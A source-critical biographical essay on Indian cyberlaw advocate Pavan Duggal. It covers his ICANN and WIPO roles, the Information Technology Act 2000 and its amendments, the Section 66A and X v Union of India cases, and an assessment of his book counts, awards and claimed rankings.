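# Pavan Duggal: career of an Indian cyberlaw advocate, from the Information Technology Act 2000 to AI law

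## Education, legal practice and the first cyberlaw organisations

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who practises before the Supreme Court of India in New Delhi and has specialised since the late 1990s in cyberlaw, the law that applies to computers, networks, electronic records and conduct online. The field draws on several older branches of law and covers the validity of electronically signed contracts, the punishment for breaking into computers, disputes over web addresses, and the liability of websites for what their users post. Much of Indian cyberlaw now rests on the Information Technology Act 2000, but Duggal was working in the field before Parliament passed the Act. Since about 2018 he has also worked on the law of artificial intelligence.

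Most of the online biographical material about Duggal comes from him or from organisations he runs, even when a United Nations agency or a conference hosts it. These profiles are reasonable evidence for offices and dates, which he would know, but much weaker evidence for claims that he was the first to do something. Court notices and the archives of internet bodies cover less of his career, but they settle some points that the profiles leave unclear.

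The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) lists two degrees for Duggal, a BA Honours in History from St. Stephen's College (1982–1985) and an LLB from the Campus Law Centre in Delhi (1985–1988). On his LinkedIn profile, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, he dates his work as a Supreme Court advocate from October 1988. He had therefore been an advocate for about ten years when he started his first internet ventures.

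### Advocate and Senior Advocate

An advocate in India is a lawyer enrolled to plead before the courts. Senior Advocate is a higher rank, which the Supreme Court or a High Court may confer under section 16 of the Advocates Act 1961, as LatestLaws' *Supreme Court designates Five Lawyers as ‘Senior Advocates’* (2015) explains. The rank marks standing at the bar, and those who hold it argue cases that other lawyers prepare and file. Only an "advocate-on-record" may file cases in the Supreme Court, according to ETV Bharat's *SC designates 39 lawyers including Bansuri Swaraj as senior advocates* (2024), and the court holds examinations for that status twice a year.

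Duggal received the rank of Senior Advocate in July 2026. Most published profiles are older and give his title as "Advocate". The Indian broadcaster NDTV's author page, *Pavan Duggal*, lists him as a "Senior Advocate" with 37 years of practice.

The Delhi High Court designated Duggal a Senior Advocate in July 2026. The court's *Interview Schedule for Designation of Senior Advocates* (2026) lists Duggal for an interview on 3 May. On the evening of 9 July the full court, meaning all the judges sitting together, approved 85 new Senior Advocates. Duggal is on the list published that day in Jha and Saluja's *85 lawyers including 11 women conferred Senior Advocate designation* (2026), which reports that 231 lawyers had applied and that a committee had assessed and marked them. By their sources' count, 86 met the criteria, so the judges turned down only one of those who reached the final stage.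 ThePrint's *Delhi HC designates 85 lawyers as senior advocates* (2026), a news agency report, also names Duggal but dates the meeting to Friday 10 July. The court's *Corrigendum* (2026), which corrects some of the names, supports the earlier date because it refers to a notification of 9 July.

The Supreme Court runs a separate process. Its notice of 10 April, *Designation of Senior Advocate* (2026), lists all 357 applicants in the 2026 round, and Duggal is not among them. The court's index of notices, *Senior Advocates Designation*, shows that every designation from mid-December 2024 to the end of July 2026 went to former High Court judges, so he could not have received the rank there during that period either. The 357 applicants were still waiting on 1 December 2026, when Roy (2026), in *Supreme Court forms 7-judge committee to designate Senior Advocates; 357 lawyers apply*, reported that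 the court expected to finish before its Chief Justice retires in February 2027. NDTV's description of Duggal as "Senior Advocate, practising at Supreme Court of India" is thus accurate, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the Supreme Court gave him the title.

### ICANN and the membership question

The earliest outside record of Duggal's internet work comes from ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. When ICANN began work in 1998, its constitution called for internet users at large to choose nine directors, but nobody had settled who those users were or how they would vote. Three "supporting organisations", made up of the businesses and engineers who run the naming and addressing systems, would each choose three directors. Conrades (1999), a member of ICANN's first board and co-chair of the committee that took up the problem, described this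 plan to a meeting in Singapore.

The Membership Advisory Committee had to propose a structure for ICANN's at-large membership, according to a draft report by the committee and Harvard's Berkman Center. More than 80 people applied to join the committee, according to Internet News' *ICANN Announces Membership Committee Appointees*. ICANN's archived *Biographies* lists twelve members, and Duggal is the only one from India. George Conrades, a former IBM executive, and Greg Crew, an Australian telecommunications executive, came from ICANN's board. Kanchana Kanchanasut administered Thailand's .th domain and Oscar Robles Mexico's .mx, Siegfried Langenbach owned a German internet provider, and Nii Quaynor had built some of the first public networks in West Africa. Izumi Aizu, Daniel Kaplan and Tadao Takahashi came from internet associations in Asia, France and Brazil. Duggal was one of the lawyers,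 along with Diane Cabell of Boston and Dan Steinberg of Ottawa. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard attended without a vote.

There was no electoral roll for a worldwide electorate of internet users. If anyone with an e-mail address could join, one person could register many times, and a company or a government could enrol its staff in bulk. A membership fee could pay for identity checks, but it would keep out users in poorer countries, whom the scheme was partly meant to reach. Conrades, Crew and Zittrain submitted the committee's Singapore report in March 1999. Its headings follow the same problems: who counts as a member, whether to have classes of membership, how to authenticate people, what to charge and how to run the vote.

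In May 1999 the committee recommended opening membership to "any Internet user with access and verifiable identity", not only to holders of domain names or network addresses (ICANN, *Recommendations of the Membership Advisory Committee*, 1999). The membership would mainly represent people and organisations that the supporting organisations did not. At its meeting of 27 May, the board did not adopt the scheme outright but told staff to report on how such an election would work and its legal consequences (ICANN, *At-Large Membership Structure*, 1999). A Membership Implementation Task Force then took over practical matters such as online election procedures. ICANN's *At Large Membership* (1999) records a public call for volunteers that November, and Duggal's own CV also lists membership of the task force.

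ICANN held only one worldwide user election, in 2000, for five board seats. eWeek's *ICANN mulls cutting public input* reported that a later committee proposed cutting users' share of the board from nine seats to six and letting only domain name owners vote, which civil liberties advocates attacked as a gift to corporate interests. ICANN eventually dropped direct elections and had a Nominating Committee choose part of the board.

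Duggal also sat on ICANN's Nominating Committee, for the Asia-Pacific region, in 2003 and 2004. On 6 February 2003, someone using the account of Saakshar Publications sent his CV to the public comment list of ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual users (Saakshar Publications 2003, *Nominating Committee*). The advisory committee announced its delegates on 19 February. A few years earlier, Duggal had served on the committee that recommended an open membership of users, whereas the Nominating Committee chose directors in the users' place. Both committees worked as groups, so their membership lists show that he was a member but not what positions he took.

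### Deciding domain-name disputes

The other international role in Duggal's early CVs also concerns domain names. Anyone can register an unused web address, even one that contains somebody else's trademark. Suing over it is slow, and the two sides are often in different countries. WIPO ran a consultation on the problem in 1998 and 1999, and Duggal took part in its regional meeting in Hyderabad, according to his 2003 CV. ICANN then adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which every registrant of a .com address accepts in the registration contract.

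A trademark owner files a complaint under the UDRP with a provider such as WIPO, and a panel of one or three outside experts decides it on written submissions. The owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant both registered and used it in bad faith. If a stranger registered a car maker's name, left the site empty and offered to sell the domain name to the company for a large sum, the car maker would probably win and the panel would order the transfer. A family that shares the name and runs its own website there would probably keep the domain name.

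WIPO keeps a roster of panellists and appoints from it case by case, considering language, nationality, experience and availability. Only the appointed panel can decide the case. Earlier decisions do not strictly bind it, but panels try to stay consistent with them, according to WIPO's overview of panel practice. Duggal's profiles have listed him as a member of WIPO's panel since at least 2003. He is also listed with a second provider, the Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre (ADNDRC), which hosts *A Brief Profile of Dr. Pavan Duggal*. Being listed makes a lawyer eligible for appointment, and some listed panellists decide far more cases than others.

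### Cyberlaws.Net and the organisations around it

ICANN's biography of Duggal is also the best early account of his work in India. It describes him as a "cyberlaw consultant" and the founder of four ventures. Cyberlaw Asia and Cyberlaw India campaigned for legislation in the region and in India, the Cyberlaw Association promoted the field online, and Cyberarbitration offered to settle disputes online, without a court. Duggal was also advising several prospective internet service providers, a new kind of client in a country that had only just opened the business to private companies. He presented recent judgments and legal aid on "Apex Judgements", a programme on national television.

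Duggal probably supplied this text himself. It refers to him as "Pavan" throughout, and the 2003 CV repeats phrases from it, including the commitment to "the passing of dynamic cyberlaws". ICANN's publication of the text shows what Duggal was telling an international body at the time and rules out later embellishment, but it does not independently confirm how large or active the ventures were. The CV adds that Cyberlaw India had members and tried to raise awareness of the law, but neither text gives a membership figure or mentions a dispute that Cyberarbitration resolved.

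Duggal is president of Cyberlaws.Net, a consultancy that most later profiles list first among his ventures. According to the CV, it gives online advice about cyberlaw and electronic commerce. On LinkedIn, Duggal dates it to 1998. ICANN's biography, written in 1998 or early 1999, names the four other ventures but omits this one, so the founding year depends on his own later account. The omission is only weak evidence against that date, since a consultancy can operate under its owner's name for some time before it has a website.

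Duggal's 2003 CV and *A Brief Profile of Pavan Duggal*, hosted by the ITU, a United Nations agency, both describe Cyberlaws.Net as the first consultancy of its kind on the internet. Duggal wrote both documents, and neither compares the firm with any other. Diane Cabell, who served with him on the ICANN committee, had already co-founded the Global Cyberlaw Network, an international society of internet lawyers. Because the network was a society rather than a consultancy, it does not refute the claim, which might be true under a sufficiently narrow definition.

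The same LinkedIn entry dates the law firm, Pavan Duggal Associates, to January 1998. The firm's practice extends beyond cyberlaw, the field Duggal is known for. The ITU profile lists intellectual property, information security, defence, biotechnology, corporate law and business process outsourcing, in which Indian companies run call centres and back offices for foreign clients.

The later organisations mostly teach or hold meetings. Duggal is the founder and honorary chancellor of Cyberlaw University, an online course provider, according to *Pavan Duggal*, a page from Globethics, an ethics foundation on whose board he sits. The university held a virtual session on preventing cybercrime in April 2023. Since March 2014 he has directed the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime and Cybersecurity, an annual meeting that Cyberlaws.Net organises. In January 2015 he became chairman of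 the International Commission on Cyber Security Law, a body founded by him rather than by governments. A few months later, at a United Nations summit meeting in Geneva, he called for an international convention on cyberlaw and cybersecurity, according to his ITU profile. He added the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub in June 2018.

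## The Information Technology Act 2000: Duggal's part, criticisms and court work

Duggal's first ventures campaigned for a statute that India did not yet have. At the end of the 1990s, Indian law still assumed that documents were on paper. Pramod Mahajan, the minister for information technology, gave an example on 15 May 2000, when the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, debated the Information Technology Bill. He said the government had wanted to present a 2,000-page report on a CD-ROM, but Lok Sabha officials refused it because ministers could lay only papers before the House (Lok Sabha, *Discussion On The Information Technology Bill, 1999*, 2000). The Lok Sabha passed the bill the next day, and the upper house took it up on 17 May, the last day of the session (Rajya Sabha, *The Information Technology Bill, 2000*, 2000). The Act came into force on 17 October 2000, according to Jha's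 article *SUPREME COURT ON 66A, A LEAP IN THE RIGHT DIRECTION*, written for Common Cause, a society that later challenged parts of the Act in court.

### What the Act did

Where another law requires information in writing, the Act accepts an electronic version if people can still open and use it later. Mondaq's *Cyberlaw In India* (2001), an early guide for companies, explains this rule and the scheme for digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a record, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Licensed "certifying authorities" issue certificates that tie keys to people, since a key alone does not identify its owner. A government controller supervises these authorities.

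The Act also dealt with computer misuse. Anyone who broke into a computer, copied its data or planted a virus without the owner's permission had to pay the victim compensation of up to ten million rupees. A government officer with the powers of a civil court decided these claims. Hacking, which meant destroying or altering information while intending or expecting to cause wrongful loss, became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Section 67 made it an offence to publish obscene material electronically.

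Section 79 covered intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. Its original version protected "network service providers" from liability under the Act if they could prove that they had not known of an offence or had taken all due care to prevent it.

### Duggal's part in the Act

One of Duggal's self-written profiles credits him with "foundational inputs" to the Act. His WIPO profile is more modest and lists a discussion forum on implementing the Act, not drafting it.

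Mahajan did not mention Duggal when he introduced the bill in either House. He said that the government had redrafted it about 150 times, and he credited the chairman of the parliamentary committee that had examined it with getting it through that session. The committee made about 36 recommendations, and the government accepted all but two: compulsory registration of websites and a register of visitors to cyber cafés. Mahajan also told the Lok Sabha that the government had published the draft and that the public debate on it had gone to the committee. Duggal, who was campaigning for such a law, may well have contributed to that debate. But nothing in either speech links him to any clause, so the word "foundational" is his own estimate.

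Duggal's commentary on the finished Act is easier to trace. The Mondaq guide appeared in September 2001 under the contributor name "Cyberlaws", with no individual author named. It criticises the Act for excluding land and buildings despite aiming to promote electronic commerce, "a reasoning which defies logic". Four years later, CIOL's *Loopholes in IT Act nags Indian corporates* quoted Duggal making the same complaint in nearly the same words, so he or his consultancy, Cyberlaws.Net, probably wrote the guide.

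### Early criticisms and the Baazee.com arrest

The guide lists 13 concerns about the Act but ends by calling it "a great achievement". The Act did not define domain names or set out who had rights in them, and it did not cover copyright, trademarks or patents. It did not apply to wills, trusts, powers of attorney, negotiable instruments such as cheques, or contracts for the sale of land. It allowed government offices to accept electronic documents but gave citizens no right to insist on it. Its offences did not include online stalking, harassment or defamation.

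Some of these gaps were deliberate. Mahajan told the Rajya Sabha that a separate digital copyright law would have to follow, along with changes to customs and tax law. Excluding land also made more sense than Duggal suggested, because a land sale in India involves stamp duty and registration as well as a contract, and the Act did not put those steps online. Shivraj Patil, an opposition member, had already raised the same objection in the Lok Sabha in May 2000, asking why two people could agree the sale of a Mercedes by computer but not the sale of a house.

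In December 2004 police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the head of the auction site Baazee.com, after a user offered an obscene video clip for sale there. The arrest alarmed Indian technology companies, and Duggal spoke about the Act at a conference in Bangalore a few months later. He repeated his points about domain names, intellectual property and excluded transactions, but his most serious warning was about section 80, which let a deputy superintendent of police enter a public place and arrest without warrant anyone he reasonably suspected had committed, or was about to commit, an offence under the Act. Duggal called this "penalizing intention", according to CIOL. The phrase overstates the section's effect, since it gave a power of arrest and a court could still convict only for an actual offence. Duggal also had a more practical worry, that officers would use the power to harass companies.

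Members of Parliament had raised that worry too. Satyavrat Chaturvedi, whose district was troubled by armed gangs, said in the Lok Sabha's *Further discussion on the Information Technology Bill, 1999* (2000) that police there had abused similar powers so badly that the state government had to withdraw them. He expected officers to start walking into village computer schools. The government replied that other Indian statutes already contained such powers. Chaturvedi also attacked section 55, which protected the rulings of the Act's appeal tribunal even if the government had set the tribunal up defectively, and asked how India would prosecute offenders in countries with which it had no extradition treaty. Both points reappear in the 2001 guide.

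None of the remarks CIOL reports concern section 79, although it was the section most relevant to whether a marketplace should be liable for what its users sold.

### The amendments of 2008

Parliament rewrote much of the Act in December 2008, and the changes dealt most fully with the Baazee.com problem. The new definition of an intermediary names online auction sites and marketplaces, along with search engines and web hosts. Under the new section 79, a company is not liable for other people's content if it merely gives access to a communication system, or if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. It must also take due care and follow government guidelines. It loses the protection if it helps to commit the unlawful act or fails to remove material promptly once it has "actual knowledge" or a notice from the government.

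The amendments also added many of the missing offences, including identity theft, cheating by impersonation, publishing images of a person's private parts without consent, and cyberterrorism. They removed the cap on compensation and sent claims above 50 million rupees to the ordinary courts. They did little more on intellectual property than preserve existing rights under the Copyright Act and the Patents Act. They moved the list of excluded transactions to a schedule but kept land sales on it.

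The amendment widened the surveillance powers that critics had opposed. The 2001 guide had warned that governments would misuse the power to intercept messages. The amended section 69 added the investigation of any offence to the grounds for interception and set a prison term of up to seven years for anyone who failed to assist.

Duggal told Bhatia (2015), in *Legislative language must ensure balance between curbing rights and protecting them*, that both Houses had passed the 2000 Act and the 2008 amendments "without discussion". He was wrong about the 2000 Act. The Lok Sabha debated the bill over two days, with four hours recommended, and the Rajya Sabha set aside another two hours. The debate does support a weaker claim, that some members were poorly prepared to discuss the bill. Chaturvedi complained that members had not had time to read the committee's report. Subodh Mohite, who supported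 the bill, admitted that he had not fully understood it and guessed that at least half the members knew too little about the technology.

He was right about the Lok Sabha in 2008. In the Lok Sabha's *Passing Of The Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2006* (2008), the minister, A. Raja, moved the bill in one sentence, the chair put the question immediately, and the House started on the clauses amid interruptions. Dozens of government amendments followed, and members adopted new criminal offences and powers to intercept messages and block websites without a speech for or against them. Jha attributes the hurry to the terrorist attack on Mumbai a month earlier.

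### Section 66A and the Common Cause petition

The provision that caused the most trouble was section 66A, which came into force with the other amendments on 27 October 2009. It punished three kinds of message with up to three years in prison and a fine:

- information that was "grossly offensive" or menacing;
- information that the sender knew to be false and sent persistently to cause annoyance, inconvenience, danger, insult, ill will or similar effects;
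- e-mail meant to annoy or inconvenience the recipient, or to mislead the recipient about where it came from.

The second and third categories both depended on "annoyance", which the Act did not define. Police in Maharashtra arrested two young women over a Facebook post that questioned the shutdown of their city after a politician's death. Police in Puducherry arrested a businessman for a tweet about the finance minister's son. In May 2013 the Supreme Court ordered the police to get a senior officer's approval before arresting anyone under the section, according to PRS Legislative Research's *A background to Section 66A of the IT Act 2000*.

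Duggal told Bhatia that he had been "crystal clear from the beginning" that the section would cause trouble, and that he had written and spoken about the need to revisit it. He gave this interview four days after the Supreme Court struck the section down, so it is good evidence of his view in 2015 but weaker evidence of what he had said in 2009. In his view, Parliament had meant to target cyberbullying but had worded the section so loosely that it could apply to almost anyone. The 2001 guide, which he probably wrote, had itself called for an offence of online harassment.

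Duggal also says that he prepared Common Cause's petition against the section. Common Cause filed the petition on 9 January 2013, and the court heard it together with the case of Shreya Singhal, a law student, according to Common Cause's *WP 21 of 2013*. Frontline lists Common Cause among the nine other petitioners. Common Cause's summary of the case does not name the lawyer who drafted the petition, so Duggal's own statement is the only source given here for his part in it. His claim is plausible, because in India one lawyer often drafts a petition that another files and a third argues, and published judgments usually name only the lawyers who appear in court.

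### Why the Supreme Court struck the section down

The court decided *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* on 24 March 2015. India's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and allows Parliament to restrict it only on listed grounds. The government relied on four of them, and Jha explains why the judges rejected each. The public order ground failed because a person could commit the offence by annoying a single recipient, with no risk of disorder. Defamation failed because it requires harm to a reputation, which an annoying message need not cause. Incitement failed because the section also covered people who merely discussed or advocated a view. Decency failed because a grossly offensive message need not be obscene.

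The judges also found the section too vague to apply. If two trained judges could disagree about whether a message was "grossly offensive", an ordinary user could not know what was legal and would keep quiet to be safe. The government offered to administer the section reasonably, but the court replied that one government's promise could not bind the next. Duggal agreed with the court on this point in his interview. The court accepted the government's argument that the internet differs enough from print and broadcasting for Parliament to create separate offences for it. The court also kept section 69A, the power to block websites, because it had procedural safeguards.

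Duggal's one reservation was about the e-mail clause. He told Bhatia that India was among the world's largest producers of spam and that the court should have considered the clause separately. Marda (2015), writing the day after the judgment, described spam as the section's original target. The parliamentary record fits that description poorly, because the section already covered offensive and false messages when the government added the e-mail clause on the day the Lok Sabha voted.

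Duggal is partly right, because a ban on disguising the origin of a message is fairly precise, and the judges could perhaps have kept it. The rest of the clause punished e-mail sent to cause "annoyance or inconvenience", undefined terms that also appeared in the second category. The clause was also a poor spam law, because it did not mention bulk or commercial mail and defined e-mail to include almost any electronic message. Parliament could write a better spam law from scratch.

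Cases under Section 66A were still pending after the judgment, and in October 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) was examining a nationwide report on them.

### X v. Union of India

*Shreya Singhal* also narrowed the duties of intermediaries such as Google and Facebook. The court held that an intermediary has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material only when a court orders its removal, or when the government or one of its agencies gives notice. Otherwise these companies would have to judge millions of private complaints. The ruling left victims with a practical problem, because users can copy a picture to other websites while a court orders one website to delete it.

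Duggal worked on this problem in the Delhi High Court case *X v Union of India* (2021). A woman found that somebody had taken ordinary photographs from her private Facebook and Instagram accounts and put them on a pornographic website with derogatory captions. They drew about 15,000 views in a week, and her complaints to the police and the national cybercrime portal achieved nothing. After the court ordered the photographs removed, users reposted them on other sites. The police said they could not promise to erase them from the internet.

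The Delhi High Court (2023) decided a later case with almost the same name that did concern intimate images. Saurabh Kirpal was the amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the court without representing a party, according to Bar and Bench's *Removal of obscene pictures, videos from YouTube, Google*.

In August 2020 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani asked what orders a court should make in such a case, to whom, and how the police could stop the material from resurfacing. He appointed Duggal as amicus curiae. Duggal filed two sets of written submissions that autumn and then argued orally. He explained the IT Act and its rules to the judge, including one that obliges officials to carry out a court's blocking order, and stressed that section 79 protects intermediaries only if they meet certain conditions. He also recommended that courts act directly. The ministry for information technology objected that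 Parliament had not intended this and had given the police a role in protecting privacy.

The companies raised technical objections as well as legal ones. Internet providers said that encryption meant they could block only whole sites, not single pages. Google said that it indexes pages that others control and needs the exact address of each one. It also pointed out that software cannot tell a lawful photograph from an unlawful one when only the surroundings differ. This was the hard part of the case, because the same picture was harmless on the woman's own profile.

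On 20 April 2021, Bhambhani found that putting the photographs on such a site was, on the face of it, an offence under section 67, even though they were not obscene in themselves. He ordered the police to have the pictures removed from every site within 24 hours of receiving their addresses from the woman. Google, Yahoo, Bing and DuckDuckGo also had 24 hours to drop the listed pages from their results worldwide, and had to try to find exact copies with automated tools. If the pictures appeared somewhere new, the woman could write to the investigating officer, who had at most 72 hours from receiving her message to tell the site to remove them. A company that disobeyed risked losing its protection under section 79.

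The judge also set out a template for future cases. A website should remove the material within 24 hours of a court order and preserve the evidence for at least 180 days. If a company objects to a later request about a repost, it must comply first and go to court afterwards. This deals with Google's point about context, because the victim and the police identify the unlawful copy and the software does not have to.

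The Delhi High Court thanked Duggal for "invaluable assistance", a courtesy that courts often extend to an amicus. The decision by the judge, Bhambhani, to send orders directly to the search engines is better evidence of Duggal's influence, because he had recommended this and the ministry had opposed it. It is harder to tell how much of the rest came from Duggal, because Bhambhani presented the discussion of foreign cases as his own and took most of the deadlines from government rules issued in February 2021, after Duggal's written submissions.

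The template weakens protection for free speech because a platform must take down a reposted picture on a police notice, before any judge has looked at the new page. Bhambhani thought this was consistent with *Shreya Singhal* because he counted the police as a government agency whose notice gives a company actual knowledge. He also thought leaving the picture up would do more harm than wrongly removing it for a time. That argument is persuasive for a stranger's photograph on a pornographic site, but less so for a news report that reproduces a disputed image.

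Enforcement abroad is uncertain too. Bhambhani based the worldwide order on *Google v. Equustek*, in which Canada's Supreme Court had told Google to remove a company's websites from its results everywhere. Google then obtained an order from an American court barring enforcement of the Canadian injunction in the United States.

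## Books, honours and rankings, and what each rests on

Duggal has also written about cyberlaw, first as a newspaper columnist and then mostly in books. He wrote a weekly column, "Brief Cases", for the *Economic Times* for nearly a decade, according to his instructor page on Udemy, an online course site. The 2026 page credits him with 203 books in one passage and 202 in another. The count in 2022 was 179.

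### What the book count includes

The ITU hosts a list of Duggal's books from the spring of 2023. It has 191 numbered entries, but the e-book and paperback of the same work get separate numbers. *Cyber Security Law* is number 1, and its paperback is number 2. Sixty-one entries are paperbacks of the title listed just before them, entry 140 repeats entry 139, and four others are later editions of earlier books. That leaves about 125 different titles.

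The figure of 203 almost certainly continues this numbering. Udemy's page lists *AGI and Law*, released in July 2025, as the 201st book, so the total had risen by only ten in a little over two years. If the 201 counted each title once, Duggal would have had to publish about 75 new titles in that time, and the page names four. If the 203 continues the same numbering, he had written at most about 137 different titles by 2026. Counting formats separately has some basis, since each format usually has its own catalogue number, but most readers will take "203 books" to mean 203 works.

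Most of the links in the list lead to Amazon. Duggal's sales page for *Cyber Security Law (Paperback)* lists Amazon.com as the publisher, 2019 as the publication year and 2015 as the copyright year, so the book seems to have come out first as an e-book and four years later in paperback. At least 18 other paperbacks have ISBNs close to this book's, so he probably turned much of his back catalogue into paperbacks at about the same time. He probably self-published most of the titles through Amazon. Two other titles link to Notion Press, an Indian self-publishing company. The list also includes books sold by Universal Law, an Indian legal publisher, a volume from Globethics, a handbook for a trade association and a text for the Indira Gandhi National Open University.

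Many titles cover a single new statute or technology, and Duggal wrote some of them very quickly. Time stamps in the Amazon links show that *ChatGPT & Legalities* was on sale by the end of February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Vietnam Cyber Security Law* was on sale by 2 July 2018, about three weeks after Vietnam's parliament passed the law. A guide published this early can help a company comply with a new statute, but it cannot draw on court decisions or on how regulators apply the rules.

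The same time stamps raise doubts about some dates on the Udemy page. It lists *Quantum Computing Law* as forthcoming, but Amazon had the e-book by July 2018. It dates *Artificial Intelligence Law* to 2021, but the paperback was on sale by September 2017. New editions might explain both discrepancies.

### The larger works

*Cyber Law*, a commentary on the IT Act, is probably the most useful of the books for a practising lawyer. According to Duggal's page *Cyber Law (2nd Edition)*, the book goes through the Act section by section and includes the rules, policies and government notifications made under it. Lawyers need these together because much of the detail, such as the duties of intermediaries, is in the rules rather than the Act. The second edition adds the main court rulings since the first. Commentaries like this go out of date quickly. One that explained Section 66A in 2014, for example,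 was wrong about the law a year later.

*Mobile Law* (2013) deals with the law of mobile phones and similar devices. A press headline that year called it India's first treatise on mobile law. The ITU list has 17 other Duggal titles containing "mobile" or "mobility", on subjects including banking, payments, contracts, privacy and child protection. The treatise reached three editions, with links to Universal Law's shop. A commercial publisher has little reason to reissue a book that nobody buys, so the editions are decent evidence that lawyers or students were using it.

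The list also includes a student textbook in two editions, a book on the law of intermediaries and another on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme.

It is harder to judge how far courts and scholars rely on any of these. Duggal's Udemy profile describes *Artificial Intelligence – Some Legal Principles* as "cited in AI law courses globally", but does not name a course. It also mentions certificates of honour from several Chief Justices of India for "landmark publications", without naming the judges or the books. A judgment that relied on the commentary to settle a point of law would be stronger evidence, because it would show that a judge had found the book useful.

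### Awards and professional listings

The details in this table come from Duggal's profile on Udemy. A dash means that the profile leaves the point out.

| Honour | Year | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordre du Mérite de Budapest | 2011 | Economic Crime Division, Council of Europe | Contributions to European legal frameworks |
| Delhi Gaurav Award | 2015 | — | Professional achievement in cyberlaw |
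| Udbhav Shikhar Samman | 2020 | — | Contributions to Indian literature and to legal knowledge |
| National Gaurav Award | 2023 | — | — |
| Lifetime Achievement Award | — | Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | — |
| Leading Individual | — | Legal 500 Asia Pacific | — |

The Ordre du Mérite de Budapest is probably named after the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which was ten years old in 2011, rather than the city. The profile attributes the award to the Economic Crime Division in one place and to the Council of Europe as a whole in others. The first attribution is more modest and more believable. According to the profile hosted by ADNDRC, Duggal has worked with the Council of Europe as an expert on cybercrime, so officials there could well have known his work.

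*Gaurav* is Hindi for "pride". It is unclear from the profile whether the National Gaurav Award is a government honour or a private one.

Other lawyers would give the Legal 500 listing the most weight. Legal 500 is a commercial directory whose researchers rank firms and individuals each year after reading submissions from law firms and asking clients for their views. Duggal's profile does not give the practice area or the year, so it is unclear whether the listing is current.

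Udemy's page also lists him as an Honorary Distinguished Professor at Dr. B.R. Ambedkar National Law University, a Distinguished Professor at National Law University Delhi and a Practice Professor at Manav Rachna International University. ADNDRC's profile adds "Professor of Eminence in Cyber Security Law", a title from the Lex Consilium Foundation and an association of law teachers.

### BookAuthority's lists

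BookAuthority is a website that publishes lists of recommended books. Duggal's page for *Supreme Court on Indian Cyberlaw* quotes its description of the work as "One of the best Cyberlaw ebooks of all time". His page for *Cyber Sovereignty & Cyberlaw* has the same line and another about the best new e-books. According to ADNDRC's profile, *The Metaverse Law* is on a list of the nine best metaverse e-books of all time. According to Udemy's page, eight of his books are among BookAuthority's 24 best on cyberlaw.

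A place on a BookAuthority list means more when more books are competing for it. The site divides its lists finely by subject and format, though some are long. Santa Clara Law, an American law school, announced that Eric Goldman's *Internet Law: Cases & Materials* had made a list of the 100 best privacy books. There cannot have been many e-books about the metaverse when Duggal's came out, so a place among the best nine is a small distinction. His share of the cyberlaw list, one title in three, looks more impressive, but the wording of his titles may have helped. Nearly 30 of them contain the word "cyberlaw", whereas Goldman's casebook calls the same field "internet law". If the site sorts books by the words in their titles, Duggal would do well on that list whatever the quality of his books.

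### World Domain Day's top ten

World Domain Day is a conference for people who buy, sell and use internet domain names. The first took place in India on 24 August 2014, in association with the Indian Domain Owners Association. Inc42's *World Domain Day, An Event To Create Awareness Of Domain Names* listed Duggal among the speakers and called him a top cyber lawyer. He gave the session on law, according to Inc42's *India’s First World Domain Day Conference Concludes Successfully*. In *The Lowdown*, a trade news column, Jackson (2015) announced a second one-day event in New Delhi the following April, with several hundred people expected and tickets ranging from free to $59.

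The profiles claim that World Domain Day recognises Duggal as one of the world's top ten cyber lawyers. ADNDRC's version links this claim to his speaker page on the conference website. Organisers usually write such pages from the speaker's own biography, and they have reason to make the speaker sound important. The link is therefore evidence that the organisers described him this way, but it does not lead to any comparison of lawyers. Udemy's page dates the recognition to 2022, but ITU's *A Brief Profile of Pavan Duggal (CS)* from 2016 already included the claim and the same link.

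### The origin of "top four"

The best-known ranking in Duggal's profiles, that he is one of the world's top four cyber lawyers, comes from a blog post. ADNDRC's profile links the claim to *Top 10 Cyber Lawyers around the World*, published on Google's free Blogspot service on 21 May 2013. Duggal is fourth on the list, behind David R. Johnson, a former chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation; Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor; and Steven Chabinsky, a former senior FBI official. William Fisher, who also teaches at Harvard, is eighth.

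The unnamed blogger explained the method in one line at the end, "Post based on author's personal research data collecting." The blogger gave no criteria or scores, and no sign of having consulted anyone else. The entry on Duggal is a pasted biography with a stray "[edit]" beside a heading and loose footnote numbers, as text copied from Wikipedia often has. It was about ten years out of date. It credits him with three books, presents a 2002 conference as current work and lists him as a member of ICANN's Nominating Committee, which he had left long before. So the blogger probably ranked him fourth without looking at anything he had done in the previous decade.

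The same blog later repeated the claim. Duggal's description of *Cyber Security Law* calls him "acknowledged as one of the top four cyber lawyers of the world". In October 2021 the blog published *Top 10 Best Cyber Law Books* (2021), which put his book tenth and copied that description, including the top-four claim. A reader could mistake the post for a second source, but the blog was repeating its own earlier list through Duggal's sales copy.

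The World Domain Day claim may also come from the blog post, which appeared 15 months before the first conference. The post's title, "Top 10 Cyber Lawyers Around the World", closely matches the wording that Duggal's profiles attribute to the organisers. Fourth place on a list of ten would make both claims true.

Duggal's top-four ranking comes from a blog that placed him fourth in 2013. Udemy's page overstates this by describing him as "consistently ranked" in the top four, which implies several rankings over several years.

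### The chatbot claim

Since 2023 the profiles have also cited chatbots. The biography in ITU's *Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity* (2023) says Google Bard listed Duggal as the "topmost cyber lawyer in the world". ADNDRC's profile links this claim to a PDF dated 25 May 2023 on Duggal's own website. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024) added ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, but these had only placed him "amongst the top cyber lawyers".

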